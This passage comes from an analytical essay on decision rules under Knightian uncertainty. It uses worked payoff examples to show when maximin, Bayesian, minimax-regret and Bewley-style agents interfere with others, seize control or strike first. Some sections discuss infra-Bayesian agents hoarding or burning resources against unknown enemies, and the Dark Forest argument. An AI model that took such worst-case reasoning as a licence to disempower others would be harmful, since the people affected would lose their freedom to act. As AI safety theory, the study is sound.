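In the worst case, all of $\varepsilon$ falls on the loss of 20. The lower expectation of mediating is therefore

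$$10(1-\varepsilon) - 20\varepsilon = 10 - 30\varepsilon$$

This equals 4 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If she has more doubt than that, the maximin rule tells her to stay out.

A Bayesian could hold the same best guess and spread the remaining probability $\varepsilon$ evenly over all results from −20 to 10. Those results average −5, so she values mediating at $10 - 15\varepsilon$ and stays out once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.4.

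| Doubt about the best guess (ε) | Mediating, maximin | Mediating, Bayesian | Staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 2.5 | 4 |

The two disagree only between 0.2 and 0.4. Both stay out because the safe 4 is worth more than a gamble on the customers' reaction. Holding a set of beliefs changes the threshold for staying out but isn't what makes staying out the better choice.

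In general, let $g$ be the payoff of intervening on the best guess, $c$ the safe payoff, and $m$ the value the agent gives to the unspecified part. If $m$ is below $c$ and $c$ is below $g$, the threshold is

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{g-c}{g-m}$$

The maximin rule sets $m$ to the worst possible result, while a Bayesian sets it to an average that depends on her prior. If she were sure that the customers would either accept her help or do their worst, her $m$ would also be −20 and her threshold 0.2. If her average were above 4, she would mediate no matter how little she trusted her best guess.

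The threshold depends heavily on how bad the worst result is. If the shopkeeper could lose 200 instead of 20, the maximin threshold would fall from 0.2 to about 0.03. The Bayesian's would also fall, to about 0.06 if she still spread her doubt evenly. An agent that can't put a limit on its losses will therefore stay out at the slightest doubt. In such cases the recommendation depends mostly on the assumed worst loss, and how badly strangers might react can be as hard to estimate as how likely they are to react badly.

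In this example, the shopkeeper has a safe default, intervening exposes her to other people's reactions, and she has no easy way to learn about those reactions beforehand. Changing any of these conditions can reverse the advice.

Her default is safe because the quarrel can't hurt her business. If it could spread to the shop, the worst case of staying out might be worse than that of stepping in. Ambiguity about others can then push people to act. *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments* (2022) reports a main finding of earlier work on public goods: people who are more uncertain about one another contribute more, because they give more weight to the possibility that others will contribute little. The review also cites an experiment by David Kelsey and Sara le Roux in which ambiguity affected play in games more than individual decisions. Ambiguity had opposite effects in games where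 one player's effort makes the others' effort more worthwhile and games where it makes their effort less worthwhile.

Her intervention is dangerous because the customers are free to respond. If both had signed an agreement to accept her ruling, her worst-case payoff might be 5, and she should mediate at any $\varepsilon$. Their reactions could vary widely without changing this, as long as none of them brings her payoff below 4.

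The closest published result, in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023), concerns a game with several maximin players. Each player gets a noisy private signal about the state of the world and chooses one of two actions, such as investing or not. Investing becomes more attractive as more of the others invest. The players hold sets of priors, so even if they know one another's strategies, they can't say how likely the others are to have received a signal that would make them invest. In one of the paper's examples, the only equilibrium is that nobody invests.

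A player who fears that the others may have seen discouraging signals stays out, and a player who knows this has a further reason to stay out. As in the case of the two hunters who settled for hare, this supports the claim that worst-case reasoners keep to a safe default. But it doesn't support the claim that doing so leaves others unaffected, since each player who stays out makes investing less attractive to the rest.

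### The value of a reversible trial

Now suppose the same two customers quarrel every week for $N$ weeks instead of just once, and the shopkeeper can stop mediating whenever she likes. One plan is to mediate until a week earns her less than 4 and then stay out for good.

If her best guess is right, the plan earns 10 a week, which is $6N$ more than she would get by always staying out. If anything can happen, the worst case is that the customers turn on her in the first week. She then earns −20 once and 4 in every later week, so the attempt has cost her 24. They could also lull her with some good weeks first, but she would keep the extra 6 from each of those. The plan is better than always staying out if

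$$6N(1-\varepsilon) > 24\varepsilon, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \varepsilon < \frac{N}{N+4}$$

With one week, the threshold is 0.2, as before. With four weeks it is 0.5, with 16 it is 0.8, and with 96 it is 0.96. No other plan has a higher threshold, because any plan that includes mediating risks the same loss of 24, and none gains more than $6N$. Over a long series of quarrels, then, a worst-case reasoner will try to help even if she has almost no faith in her best guess. (If her earnings varied by chance from week to week, she would need a more patient stopping rule, like the one for bets on the odd-numbered bits.)

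This depends on what she is uncertain about. Here she doubts her best guess about how these customers behave across all the weeks, and one good week rules out some of the ways that guess could be wrong. If she instead leaves $\varepsilon$ unspecified afresh every week, regardless of what has happened before, she learns nothing from past weeks and the threshold stays at 0.2. The bandit of Aryal and colleagues was an example of this second case, because an unknown mechanism reset the payout rates before every pull. Two shopkeepers who both say they are 30% unsure about their customers can therefore act in opposite ways when facing the same long series of quarrels.

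It also depends on whether she can really go back. Suppose that after a failed attempt the customers hold a grudge, so that staying out earns her only $d'$ a week from then on. As $N$ grows, the threshold then approaches

$$\frac{6}{10-d'}$$

If she can return to earning 4, this is 1, and she should always make the attempt. If the grudge costs her all her profit, so that $d'$ is 0, the threshold never rises above 0.6, however many weeks there are. If they keep punishing her so that she loses 20 every week, it is 0.2 again, as if she had only one chance. Traps therefore restore the case for staying out, and that case is stronger when more of the harm is permanent.

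Treating reversibility as a yes-or-no matter discards useful information. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents with a reward for being able to return to their starting state. The reward worked when the task could be done without irreversible actions. When it couldn't, the reward gave the agents no reason to avoid further damage. As they point out, an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette would score no worse under such a reward if it also set the kitchen on fire. In one environment, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and it pushed the box permanently into a corner even though it could have pushed it somewhere less harmful.

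Sometimes the shopkeeper can learn without getting involved. Suppose a neighbour is about to mediate this week, and the customers treat all mediators alike and don't change their behaviour over time. Compared with mediating herself this week, watching first and stepping in afterwards only if it went well gives up 6 if her best guess is right and avoids a loss of 24 if the worst happens. Watching is therefore better when $24\varepsilon > 6(1-\varepsilon)$, which is when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.2. This threshold is the same as in the one-week case because she faces the same choice in the first week, but staying out now also helps her decide what to do next.

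All these thresholds depend only on what the shopkeeper gains and loses. A trial that she can end with little loss to herself may do lasting damage to the customers' friendship, and the maximin rule leaves this out unless her payoff includes it. Being able to stop with little loss gives an agent a reason to experiment on others, so protecting them also requires considering whether they can recover.

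### Does respecting boundaries keep the world predictable?

A separate argument for leaving others alone does not rely on worst cases. Critch conjectures that fairly arbitrary groups of living systems tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. Preferences vary from one agent to another, but concepts such as mutual information and causation mean much the same to everyone, so a norm based on them should be easier to agree on. He calls this "speculation, but I think there's a theorem here."

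In *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, Hallgren tries to supply the reasoning. One of his examples is "angle shooting" in poker, where a player uses a deceptive move to get information, such as pretending to match a bet without putting in the full amount. The other players had assumed that nobody would do this, so their model of the game is now wrong. If the table tolerates it, they should expect it to happen again, and their best response is to move to a table that keeps the norms. The honest players then end up playing together, without the cheats. Hallgren compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which groups of cooperators do better than groups of defectors.

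Hallgren adds a claim from active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory holds that any system that persists must act to keep its expected free energy low, which roughly means keeping the world in line with its predictions. People who respect one another's boundaries can predict one another, so Hallgren concludes that groups of such people should prevail.

The game-theoretic part of the argument works without any Knightian uncertainty. Suppose that in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates against a defector earns 0, and an agent knows for certain that its partner will cooperate until the agent first defects, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns a discounted average of 2. Defecting earns 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an average of $3(1-\gamma) + \gamma = 3 - 2\gamma$. Cooperation is therefore better whenever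 $\gamma$ is above 1/2, and the agent respects its partner because it knows how the partner would retaliate.

Knightian uncertainty weakens the case. If the agent has no idea what its partner will do, defecting guarantees 1 and cooperating in every round guarantees 0, so the maximin rule favours defection. An agent that also gives some weight $w$ to the retaliating partner can make a reversible trial by cooperating until its partner defects. Under the hypothesis that anything can happen, the trial guarantees $\gamma$, which is $1-\gamma$ less than always defecting guarantees. Under the hypothesis that the partner retaliates, the trial earns $2\gamma - 1$ more than always defecting. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the trial is worthwhile if $w$ is above 1/9. The agent cooperates because it is patient and has a hypothesis that describes its partner, while worst-case reasoning only counts against cooperating.

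The part of the argument based on predictability has a more serious problem, because wanting to predict another agent can give you a reason to breach its boundary. One of Hallgren's own examples, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, shows this. A man who wants $500 to $800 for a used computer is negotiating with a buyer who might pay $400 to $600, and they would normally settle at around $550. But the buyer is good at reading people, sees that the seller is happy with the offer, and pushes the price down. In Critch's terms, this leak of the seller's private thoughts is exfiltration, and it lets the buyer predict the seller better. Similarly, a jailer can predict where his prisoners will be tomorrow much more easily than if he let them go.

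Critch doesn't accept the premise from active inference either, and calls it a "crucial mistake" to assume that organisms minimise free energy. Many look for a good enough result rather than the best one, and the assumption overlooks bargains that would let them save energy for other goals. He thinks it more likely that organisms exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers. His objection doesn't undermine his own conjecture about norms, but it removes the support that Hallgren offers for it.

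A better argument combines predictability with Knightian uncertainty. Suppose an agent knows the rule another system follows as long as nobody crosses that system's boundary. If the agent forces its way in, that rule may no longer apply, and the agent doesn't know what will replace it. Its credal set is then narrow for staying out and wide for intruding, which favours staying out.

Unpredictability alone can give an agent that assumes the worst a reason to stay out. Suppose staying out earns 4 and crossing the boundary has an expected payoff somewhere between $5-s$ and $5+s$. A Bayesian who takes the middle of the range values crossing at 5, so she crosses however large $s$ is. A maximin agent values crossing at $5-s$, so it stays out once $s$ exceeds 1.

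The combined argument applies only when an intrusion makes the other agent harder to predict. This is plausible for a rival who can retaliate in ways nobody has seen. The argument fails for the prisoner, because imprisonment makes his behaviour more predictable. It therefore gives an agent no reason to respect others' boundaries if that agent is strong enough to leave them no means of response.

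## When does the same uncertainty favour interfering?

The shopkeeper could safely ignore her quarrelling customers because staying out earned her 4 whatever they did. Suppose instead that they might wreck her shop whether or not she gets involved. Staying out still earns 4 on her best guess, but at worst it now loses 20, the same as mediating. With a doubt of $\varepsilon$ about her best guess, the lower expectations are

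$$\text{staying out: } 4(1-\varepsilon) - 20\varepsilon = 4 - 24\varepsilon \qquad \text{mediating: } 10 - 30\varepsilon$$

Mediating is ahead by $6(1-\varepsilon)$, so she should mediate whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The two options tie when $\varepsilon$ is 1. When staying out was safe, she preferred it once $\varepsilon$ passed 0.2, but now staying out isn't strictly better at any value of $\varepsilon$.

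What matters is the gap between the two worst cases. Let $c$ and $g$ be the payoffs of staying out and intervening on the best guess, with $g$ above $c$, and let $m_d$ and $m$ be their worst payoffs. Staying out is strictly better only if $m_d$ is above $m$ and

$$\varepsilon > \frac{g-c}{(g-c)+(m_d-m)}$$

If staying out could lose her at most 14, for example, the threshold would be 0.5.

### Removing the other agent's power to act

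The shopkeeper now has a third option: she can get a court order that keeps both customers off her street. Legal fees and lost custom would leave her with −2, but this result is certain because the customers could no longer hurt her.

| Doubt about the best guess (ε) | Staying out | Mediating | Court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 7 | −2 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0.4 | −5.6 | −2 | −2 |
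| 0.5 | −8 | −5 | −2 |

The order is better than staying out when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.25, and it is the best of the three options when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.4. It is the most intrusive option and, on her best guess, the worst, so she chooses it only because she is unsure what the customers will do.

The Bayesian in the previous section, who valued mediating at $10 - 15\varepsilon$, would get the order only if $\varepsilon$ were above 0.8. Assuming the worst makes the shopkeeper use force sooner than a Bayesian would here, whereas it made her leave her customers alone sooner when staying out was safe.

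An agent that follows the maximin rule gains from anything that improves its worst case. Keeping its distance is enough if other agents can't reach it, but it may do better to control them if they can. The rule itself doesn't favour either method.

The agent can also learn more before it acts. *Is Infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning* asks whether infra-Bayesian agents that are learning what people value would try to reduce their uncertainty for this reason. The alternative it raises is that they would think learning pointless, because it could improve only their best case. The shopkeeper's choice suggests that either can happen. Suppose that for a cost of 1 she can find out whether the customers are as harmless as she thinks, then mediate if they are and get the order if they aren't. This plan scores

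$$9(1-\varepsilon) - 3\varepsilon = 9 - 12\varepsilon$$

which makes it the best option when $\varepsilon$ is between about 0.06 and 0.92. But if she has a Knightian mixture, with no weights on her two hypotheses, the inquiry guarantees only −3. The order guarantees −2, so she gets it without asking. The inquiry could be an intrusion too, if it meant reading the customers' letters.

Waiting can also reduce the need for force. If the customers quarrel every week for $N$ weeks, she can mediate until a week earns her less than −2 and get the order then. Compared with getting it at once, this gains $12N$ if her best guess is right and loses at most 18 otherwise. It is therefore better if

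$$\varepsilon < \frac{2N}{2N+3}$$

The threshold is 0.4 for one week, as before, and about 0.87 for ten weeks. But if the first attack would make her lose 20 in every later week as well, the threshold would stay at 0.4 however long the series. The risk of permanent harm is a reason to act first when others might cause it unprovoked, whereas in the previous section it was a reason to stay out because her own meddling might cause it.

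### Hypotheses that drop out

Doubt didn't affect the choice between staying out and mediating because the hypothesis that the customers might do anything contributed the same amount, $-20\varepsilon$, to both scores. Infra-Bayesian agents ignore many alarming hypotheses for this reason, and readers of the original infra-Bayesianism sequence debated how widely this applies.

One reader asked whether someone playing a row of slot machines could ignore the possibility that a meteor might smash through the ceiling at any moment. The reply was that a player who gives 95% probability to the game going on as normal and 5% to "anything could happen" will behave almost as if the game were certain to go on. Under the second hypothesis, the player dies in the worst case whatever they do, so that hypothesis can't change which action scores highest. A meteor that brought everyone bliss whatever they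 did wouldn't change it either.

The reader objected that a maximin agent would spend a lot of time on actions that keep their value even if a meteor is coming, such as tearful goodbyes. The reply was that this is true if the agent has full Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor will come. But the agent could instead assign ordinary probabilities to two hypotheses, one with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor and one on which it almost certainly won't come. It would then prepare for the meteor only in ways that take very little time or effort, such as phoning its parents.

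Some invented payoffs illustrate the difference. The last two columns give the scores, first with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 on the two hypotheses and then with no weights.

| | Normal day | Worst case if anything can happen | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play all day | 10 | 0 | 9.50 | 0 |
| Call parents, then play | 9.95 | 2 | 9.55 | 2 |
| Say goodbyes all day | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

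The agent makes the call and then plays if it uses weights, but spends every day saying goodbye if it doesn't. Using weights also determined whether the agent lent money to a stranger.

A hypothesis starts to affect the decision as soon as some action improves its worst case. The hypothesis that the customers might do anything had no bearing on whether the shopkeeper should mediate or stay out, but it mattered once she could get a court order.

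Another reader of the sequence noticed the same problem with resources. If an unknown enemy needs energy to do harm, a maximin agent might burn all the energy it can find to keep it from the enemy. The reply worked through a case with two hypotheses. Under one, the world is normal. Under the other, which has weight $w$, things can get as bad as the available energy allows. On a scale from 0 to 1, acting normally earns 1 in the normal world and guarantees 0 in the dangerous one, while burning the energy earns about $x$ in both. The agent burns it if

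$$w > 1 - x$$

The shopkeeper's choice between mediating and the court order has the same form. If we rescale her payoffs so that −20 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the order is worth 0.6, which again gives the threshold of 0.4.

Spending resources to guard against bad outcomes is ordinary risk aversion, as another reply said, but the agent still has an incentive to burn the energy. A prior that gives enough weight to the normal world restrains the agent, and the weight needed depends on the stakes. If the shopkeeper could lose 200 instead of 20, she would get the order once $\varepsilon$ passed about 0.06.

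### Two agents who fear each other

So far, only one side has feared the other. Suppose two countries face each other across a strait, and each can sink the other's fleet. If neither attacks, each gets 4. A country that attacks gets −2 whether or not the other does, because if both attack, neither has the ships left to invade. A country that waits while the other attacks gets −20.

Let $q$ be the highest probability that a country gives to an attack by the other. Waiting has a lower expectation of $4 - 24q$, so the country attacks if $q$ is above 0.25. Suppose neither country is hostile, and each puts the chance that the other is hostile at between 0 and 0.1. If hostility were the only danger, waiting would score at least 1.6 and both would wait. But each also knows that the other might attack out of fear. If it puts the chance of that, given that the other isn't hostile, at between 0 and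 0.2, then $q$ is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

and waiting scores −2.72. Both attack and get −2, though both would have got 4 if they had waited. Bayesians who used the middle of each range would put the chance of attack at 0.145 and wait.

In the stag hunt, two cautious hunters also ended up worse off, but each only deprived the other of a partner, whereas here the cautious choice is to attack. Such a conflict can arise even between agents who share a goal. Two builders who want the same house might each worry that the other will get it wrong, hoard materials to make sure they can finish it themselves, and end up fighting over the materials.

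The outcome would be worse if the countries had no probabilities at all, as in Nehama's model. If one possible type of country always attacks, the worst case of waiting is −20, so every peaceful type attacks too. Breaking ties by the best outcome doesn't help, because attacking has a strictly better worst case than waiting.

Players can avoid attacking out of fear if they choose their attitudes openly before they play, as in Lee and Walrand's model. A peaceful country known to be an optimist will wait, because it assumes the best and waiting could earn 4. The other country no longer expects it to attack out of fear, so its $q$ falls back to 0.1. It waits too, and both get 4. But the optimist's attitude has to be credible, and it loses 20 if it is wrong about its neighbour.

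### Who else might be watching?

Sinking a fleet guaranteed −2 only because there were no other countries to respond. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) drops that assumption. In it, an agent that has located another must decide whether to strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. The agent wants to survive for as long as possible but can never be certain that it has found everyone nearby. The best-known version of this decision is the Dark Forest argument, which holds that a civilisation that detects another should strike at once. According to Dam, ten of sixteen earlier treatments of the decision assume a known set of players. One of the sixteen, by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), applies a two-player game from the Cold War to first contact and warns of a "Hobbesian Trap" like the one in the strait.

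In one of Dam's examples, the located agent is a known aggressor that will attack at every later step. Over three steps, if nobody else acts, striking it gives an expected survival of 2.63 steps and holding back gives 1.91. Unobserved agents could change this by attacking the striker, helping it, or striking the aggressor themselves. Striking is better under every belief that puts the probability of any of this at 0.445 or less. Above that figure, some beliefs favour holding back, such as a belief that an unobserved agent might attack those who strike and help those who don't.

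The threshold falls as the agent looks further ahead, to 0.398 with six later steps and 0.039 with two hundred. Dam proves that, without further assumptions, the threshold is below one half for every course of action, including collaboration. So an argument for striking first that assumes nothing about unseen agents fails once the chance that one of them will act reaches one half, unless the agent knows that every other course would destroy it.

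It is tempting to conclude that an agent following the maximin rule would hold its fire, but it wouldn't. In Dam's model, unobserved agents can hold the striker's expected survival to barely more than 1.9 steps, and they can do the same to an agent that does neither. If the agent gives weight $w$ to a hypothesis under which they may do anything, the scores are roughly

$$\text{strike: } 2.63(1-w) + 1.9w \qquad \text{do neither: } 1.91(1-w) + 1.9w$$

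Under the maximin rule, striking is better at every $w$ below 1. The unseen agents drop out of the comparison, as the meteor did, so the agent acts as if there were none. Dam's threshold comes from a stricter standard, under which striking must be better for every belief in the set, while maximin requires only a better worst case.

### Failing to rescue

The maximin rule treats doing nothing like any other choice. Suppose a swimmer is struggling and a walker on the bank has a rope. The walker thinks the swimmer's chance of reaching the shore is between 0.3 and 0.9 alone, and at least 0.8 with the rope. Throwing the rope lowers the walker's utility by 1, because of the trouble and wet clothes.

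If the walker's payoff counts only his own comfort, he doesn't throw the rope, and his uncertainty about the swimmer doesn't affect that choice. If he values the swimmer's survival at 100, the lower expectation is 30 for doing nothing and at least 79 for throwing the rope, so he throws it. Uncertainty makes doing nothing look worse in this case because the walker can't predict what will happen to the swimmer without help.

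The advice reverses when helping is less predictable than waiting. Suppose the swimmer has been pulled out unconscious and the walker doesn't know how to revive him. A clumsy attempt might kill him, so the walker's set of beliefs about helping includes a survival chance of zero. Helping then guarantees less than waiting for a doctor, provided the swimmer has some definite chance of surviving until one comes.

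Someone could add a rule that a person isn't responsible for what happens when they do nothing, as Krakovna and colleagues did with their baseline. That rule would excuse the walker who kept his rope even if he knew that the swimmer would drown, so the excuse doesn't depend on his uncertainty.

### What could restore non-interference?

The shopkeeper has so far ignored what the court order does to her customers. If she counts it as a loss of $h$, the order is worth $-2-h$ to her and is the best option only when

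$$\varepsilon > \frac{12+h}{30}$$

When $h$ is 6, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and when $h$ is 18 or more, the order is never strictly best. These changes come from her concern for the customers, because more doubt about what they will do still pushes her toward the order. Doubt about $h$ itself has the opposite effect, but only because she cares about the harm. If she thinks the harm is somewhere between 6 and 18, the worst case is 18, so she never has reason to get the order.

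Caring about the customers can also be a reason to interfere. Suppose they might injure each other in the quarrel, which she would count as a further loss of 18, and an order keeping them apart would prevent it. Mediating then scores $10 - 48\varepsilon$, and even with $h$ at 18 the order is best when $\varepsilon$ is above 0.625. She could avoid this by valuing their freedom to act instead of their safety, but then non-interference is one of her values, and she doesn't need uncertainty to derive it.

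Another remedy is to ban such orders by law, so that she can't get one however frightened she is. This protects the customers from the most intrusive option, but she still won't leave them alone, since she prefers mediating to staying out at every $\varepsilon$ below 1. To guarantee that she stays out, the law would have to ban mediation too, and then her beliefs would make no difference. As her doubt grows, the banned order is worth more to her (3 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 12 at $\varepsilon = 0.8$), which gives her more reason to look for a way round the ban. A ban on actions also does nothing about the walker who keeps his rope.

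Reciprocity changes the payoffs of interfering. Dam points out that a witness who values the victim's survival, and is stronger than the victim, has a reason to act against an attacker. Suppose the shopkeeper belongs to a traders' guild that might punish members who get their neighbours banned from the street. If the punishment could bring her result down to −20, the order scores

$$-2(1-\varepsilon) - 20\varepsilon = -2 - 18\varepsilon$$

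This is lower than the score of staying out whenever $\varepsilon < 1$. Her uncertainty about the guild now counts against using force. But all three options have the same worst case, so she goes back to using her best guess and mediates.

She will leave the customers alone only if the guild treats members who stay out of quarrels better than those who step in. Suppose it compensates a member whose shop is wrecked in a quarrel she took no part in, so that staying out can lose her at most 5. Staying out now scores $4 - 9\varepsilon$ and is the best option when $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.29. Her doubt still affects her choice, since she mediates below 0.29, but it favours staying out only because the guild has made staying out safer. If the guild compensated mediators on the same terms, she would mediate at every $\varepsilon$ below 1.

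## Do other decision rules for sets of probabilities agree?

An agent with a credal set doesn't have to follow the maximin rule, and some of the alternatives would have kept the shopkeeper out of court. A small example shows how the rules differ. An agent meets a stranger, another agent that is either hostile or friendly, and the first agent knows nothing about the odds. It can leave the stranger alone or disarm it. Disarming the stranger limits the damage if it is hostile but harms relations if it is friendly.

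| | Hostile | Friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | −10 | 5 |
| Intervene | −8 | −2 |

Let $h$ be the probability that the stranger is hostile. Leaving it alone is worth $5 - 15h$ and intervening is worth $-2 - 6h$, so a Bayesian would intervene only if $h$ were above 7/9, or about 78%. The agent's credal set contains every $h$ from 0 to 1. Under the maximin rule, the agent compares the worst case of leaving the stranger alone, −10, with the worst case of intervening, −8, and therefore intervenes.

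### Optimism, pessimism and regret

Γ-maximax picks the action with the highest best-case expected value, where maximin uses the worst case. Leaving the stranger alone has a best case of 5, compared with −2 for the alternative, so the agent leaves the stranger alone. This optimism makes most sense for an agent that can learn from disappointing outcomes. The haggling algorithm is optimistic in this sense because it tries the most promising hypothesis first. In a single encounter, an optimist that is wrong about the stranger loses 10 and has no chance to use what it learned.

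The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who find both extremes unreasonable. It weights an action's best case by $\alpha$ and its worst case by $1-\alpha$. Leaving the stranger alone then scores $15\alpha - 10$ and intervening scores $6\alpha - 8$, so even a fairly pessimistic agent leaves the stranger alone, as long as its $\alpha$ is above 2/9.

Under minimax regret, the rule that Kosoy used before infra-Bayesianism, the agent chooses the action with the smallest worst-case regret. An action's regret is how much worse it does than the best available action. The rule is meant to avoid counting an action as bad for losses that no other choice would have prevented. If the stranger is hostile, the agent loses at least 8 whatever it does, so leaving the stranger alone has a regret of only 2. If the stranger is friendly, intervening has a regret of 7. These are the two actions'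 worst-case regrets, so the agent leaves the stranger alone.

A minimax-regret agent can do slightly better by randomising. If it intervenes with probability $p$, its regret is $2(1-p)$ against a hostile stranger and $7p$ against a friendly one. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at $p = 2/9$, where both are about 1.56. Randomising wouldn't help a maximin agent here, because a hostile stranger is the worst case for every $p$ and intervening always reduces the damage.

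Awkwardly, under minimax regret, an option the agent rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the agent could also attack, which would yield 3 against a hostile stranger and −15 against a friendly one. The best possible result against a hostile stranger rises from −8 to 3. The worst-case regrets become 13 for leaving the stranger alone, 11 for intervening and 20 for attacking, so the agent intervenes to disarm the stranger, whereas it would have left the stranger alone if it couldn't attack.

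### Rules that leave the choice open

Isaac Levi, who thought that an agent may decline to name a probability, defended a rule that can also leave several actions open. An action is E-admissible if at least one distribution in the credal set makes it the best available:

$$\exists\, \nu \in \kappa \;\; \forall\, a': \;\; E_\nu[r(a,b)] \ge E_\nu[r(a',b)]$$

Maximality, which Peter Walley favoured, swaps the two quantifiers. An action is maximal if no single alternative beats it under every distribution:

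$$\forall\, a' \;\; \exists\, \nu \in \kappa: \;\; E_\nu[r(a,b)] \ge E_\nu[r(a',b)]$$

Under maximality, an agent prefers one action to another only if it would pay something to swap. When there are only two actions, the two rules are equivalent, and both permit either action in the hostile-or-friendly case.

With more options, the two rules can give different results. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) compares them using six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.7.

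| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | No | No |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | No | No |

Maximin selects bet 5 and Γ-maximax selects bet 2. Bet 5 is maximal because no other single bet beats it at every chance of heads, but it is not E-admissible because it is not the best bet at any chance of heads. A maximin agent therefore takes a bet that every Bayesian with a prior from its set would turn down. If the agent can randomise, it can take bet 2 with probability 1/5 and bet 3 with probability 4/5, for an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. Bet 5 is then no longer maximal. Troffaes notes that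 maximality and E-admissibility always agree once randomised choices are allowed.

He also points out that better information can only shrink the set of options these rules permit. Maximin and Γ-maximax usually select a single option even in complete ignorance, and new information may replace it with another. In the hostile-or-friendly case, a maximin agent that learns that $h$ is at most 0.7 switches from intervening to leaving the stranger alone. For an agent that follows maximality, the same information rules out intervening, which was previously permitted.

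### Bewley's inertia

Both rules leave an agent with two permitted actions and no way to choose. Truman Bewley's answer is that it should carry on as before. In a theory that he first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, starts from a unanimity rule, by which an agent prefers $x$ to $y$ only if every distribution in its set agrees:

$$x \succ y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad E_\nu[x] > E_\nu[y] \;\text{ for all } \nu \in \kappa$$

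Maximality uses these comparisons, which leave many pairs of options with neither preferred. Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, under which the agent gives up its status quo only for something it prefers.

Bewley's reasons come from economics. On the Bayesian account, if two people with the same goals, options and information make different decisions, they must have different priors, so they should be willing to bet with each other. He finds this hard to believe, because people disagree over joint decisions every day and seldom bet on them. Under his theory, they bet only if one person's lowest probability for an event is above the other's highest. Inertia could also explain why investors avoid ventures that are hard to evaluate, and why some kinds of insurance have no market.

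Maximin doesn't have the same effects as Bewley's own theory. Bewley shows that people who follow maximin would be keen to buy insurance, and that two of them who had made different choices would want to bet with each other. He grants that maximin fits Ellsberg's experiments better, since his theory makes no prediction about them, and that it is probably a better foundation for statistics.

In the hostile-or-friendly case, intervening is better only when $h$ is above 7/9, so it is better under some distributions in the set but not others. If leaving the stranger alone is the status quo, the agent leaves it alone.

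Now suppose the agent has evidence that $h$ is between $l$ and $u$. Both actions do worse as $h$ rises, so the rules are easy to compare.

| Rule | Choice if nothing is known | Intervenes if $h$ is between $l$ and $u$ and |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Intervene | $u > 7/9$ |
| Weighted optimism and pessimism | Leave alone if $\alpha > 2/9$ | $\alpha l + (1-\alpha)u > 7/9$ |
| Minimax regret, unmixed | Leave alone | $(l+u)/2 > 7/9$ |
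| Minimax regret, mixed | Intervene with probability 2/9 | $u > 7/9$, but with certainty only if $l \ge 7/9$ |
| Γ-maximax | Leave alone | $l > 7/9$ |
| E-admissibility and maximality | Either | Permitted if $u \ge 7/9$, required if $l > 7/9$ |
| Bewley, status quo of leaving alone | Leave alone | $l > 7/9$ |
| Bewley, status quo of intervening | Intervene | $u \ge 7/9$ |

The rules disagree only if the agent's range for $h$ includes values on both sides of 7/9. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, the agent leaves the stranger alone under every rule, and if it is 0.8 to 0.95, the agent intervenes under every rule.

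Bewley's rule gives the most direct support for non-interference because it doesn't require the default to be safe. When the shopkeeper's customers might wreck her shop whether or not she got involved, maximin favoured mediating at every $\varepsilon$ below 1. Bewley's rule has her mediate only if mediating is better than staying out under every distribution in her set, including those in which the customers attack only people who meddle. If they attack her for meddling, she earns −20, when staying out would have earned 4. She therefore mediates only if $6(1-\varepsilon) > 24\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.2, just as when staying out was safe.

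She never gets the court order under the unanimity rule, because her set always includes distributions in which the customers would have left her shop alone, and there the order earns −2 instead of 4. Enough fear made the order her best option under maximin, but here more doubt only widens her set, which makes unanimity harder to reach. Each of the two countries on the strait would likewise attack only if the lowest probability it gave to an attack by the other were above 0.25. That probability was zero, so both would wait and get 4. Dam's stricter standard for striking first is the same unanimity test, since it requires striking first to be better under every belief in the set.

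This support for inaction extends to cases where most people would want the agent to act. The walker with the rope thought the swimmer's chance of reaching the shore alone was between 0.3 and 0.9. Even if he knows the rope can't reduce that chance, his set may include a distribution in which the chance is 0.9 with or without the rope, so throwing it would only get him wet. Throwing the rope is then not better under every distribution, so he does nothing, although he considers the swimmer's death a hundred times worse than getting wet.

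### Is the status quo arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that inertia favours whatever we choose to call the status quo. If the agent in the hostile-or-friendly case has already disarmed the stranger and must decide whether to give the weapons back, an agent following Bewley's rule keeps them. The payoffs and beliefs could be the same as before, with only the starting point changed.

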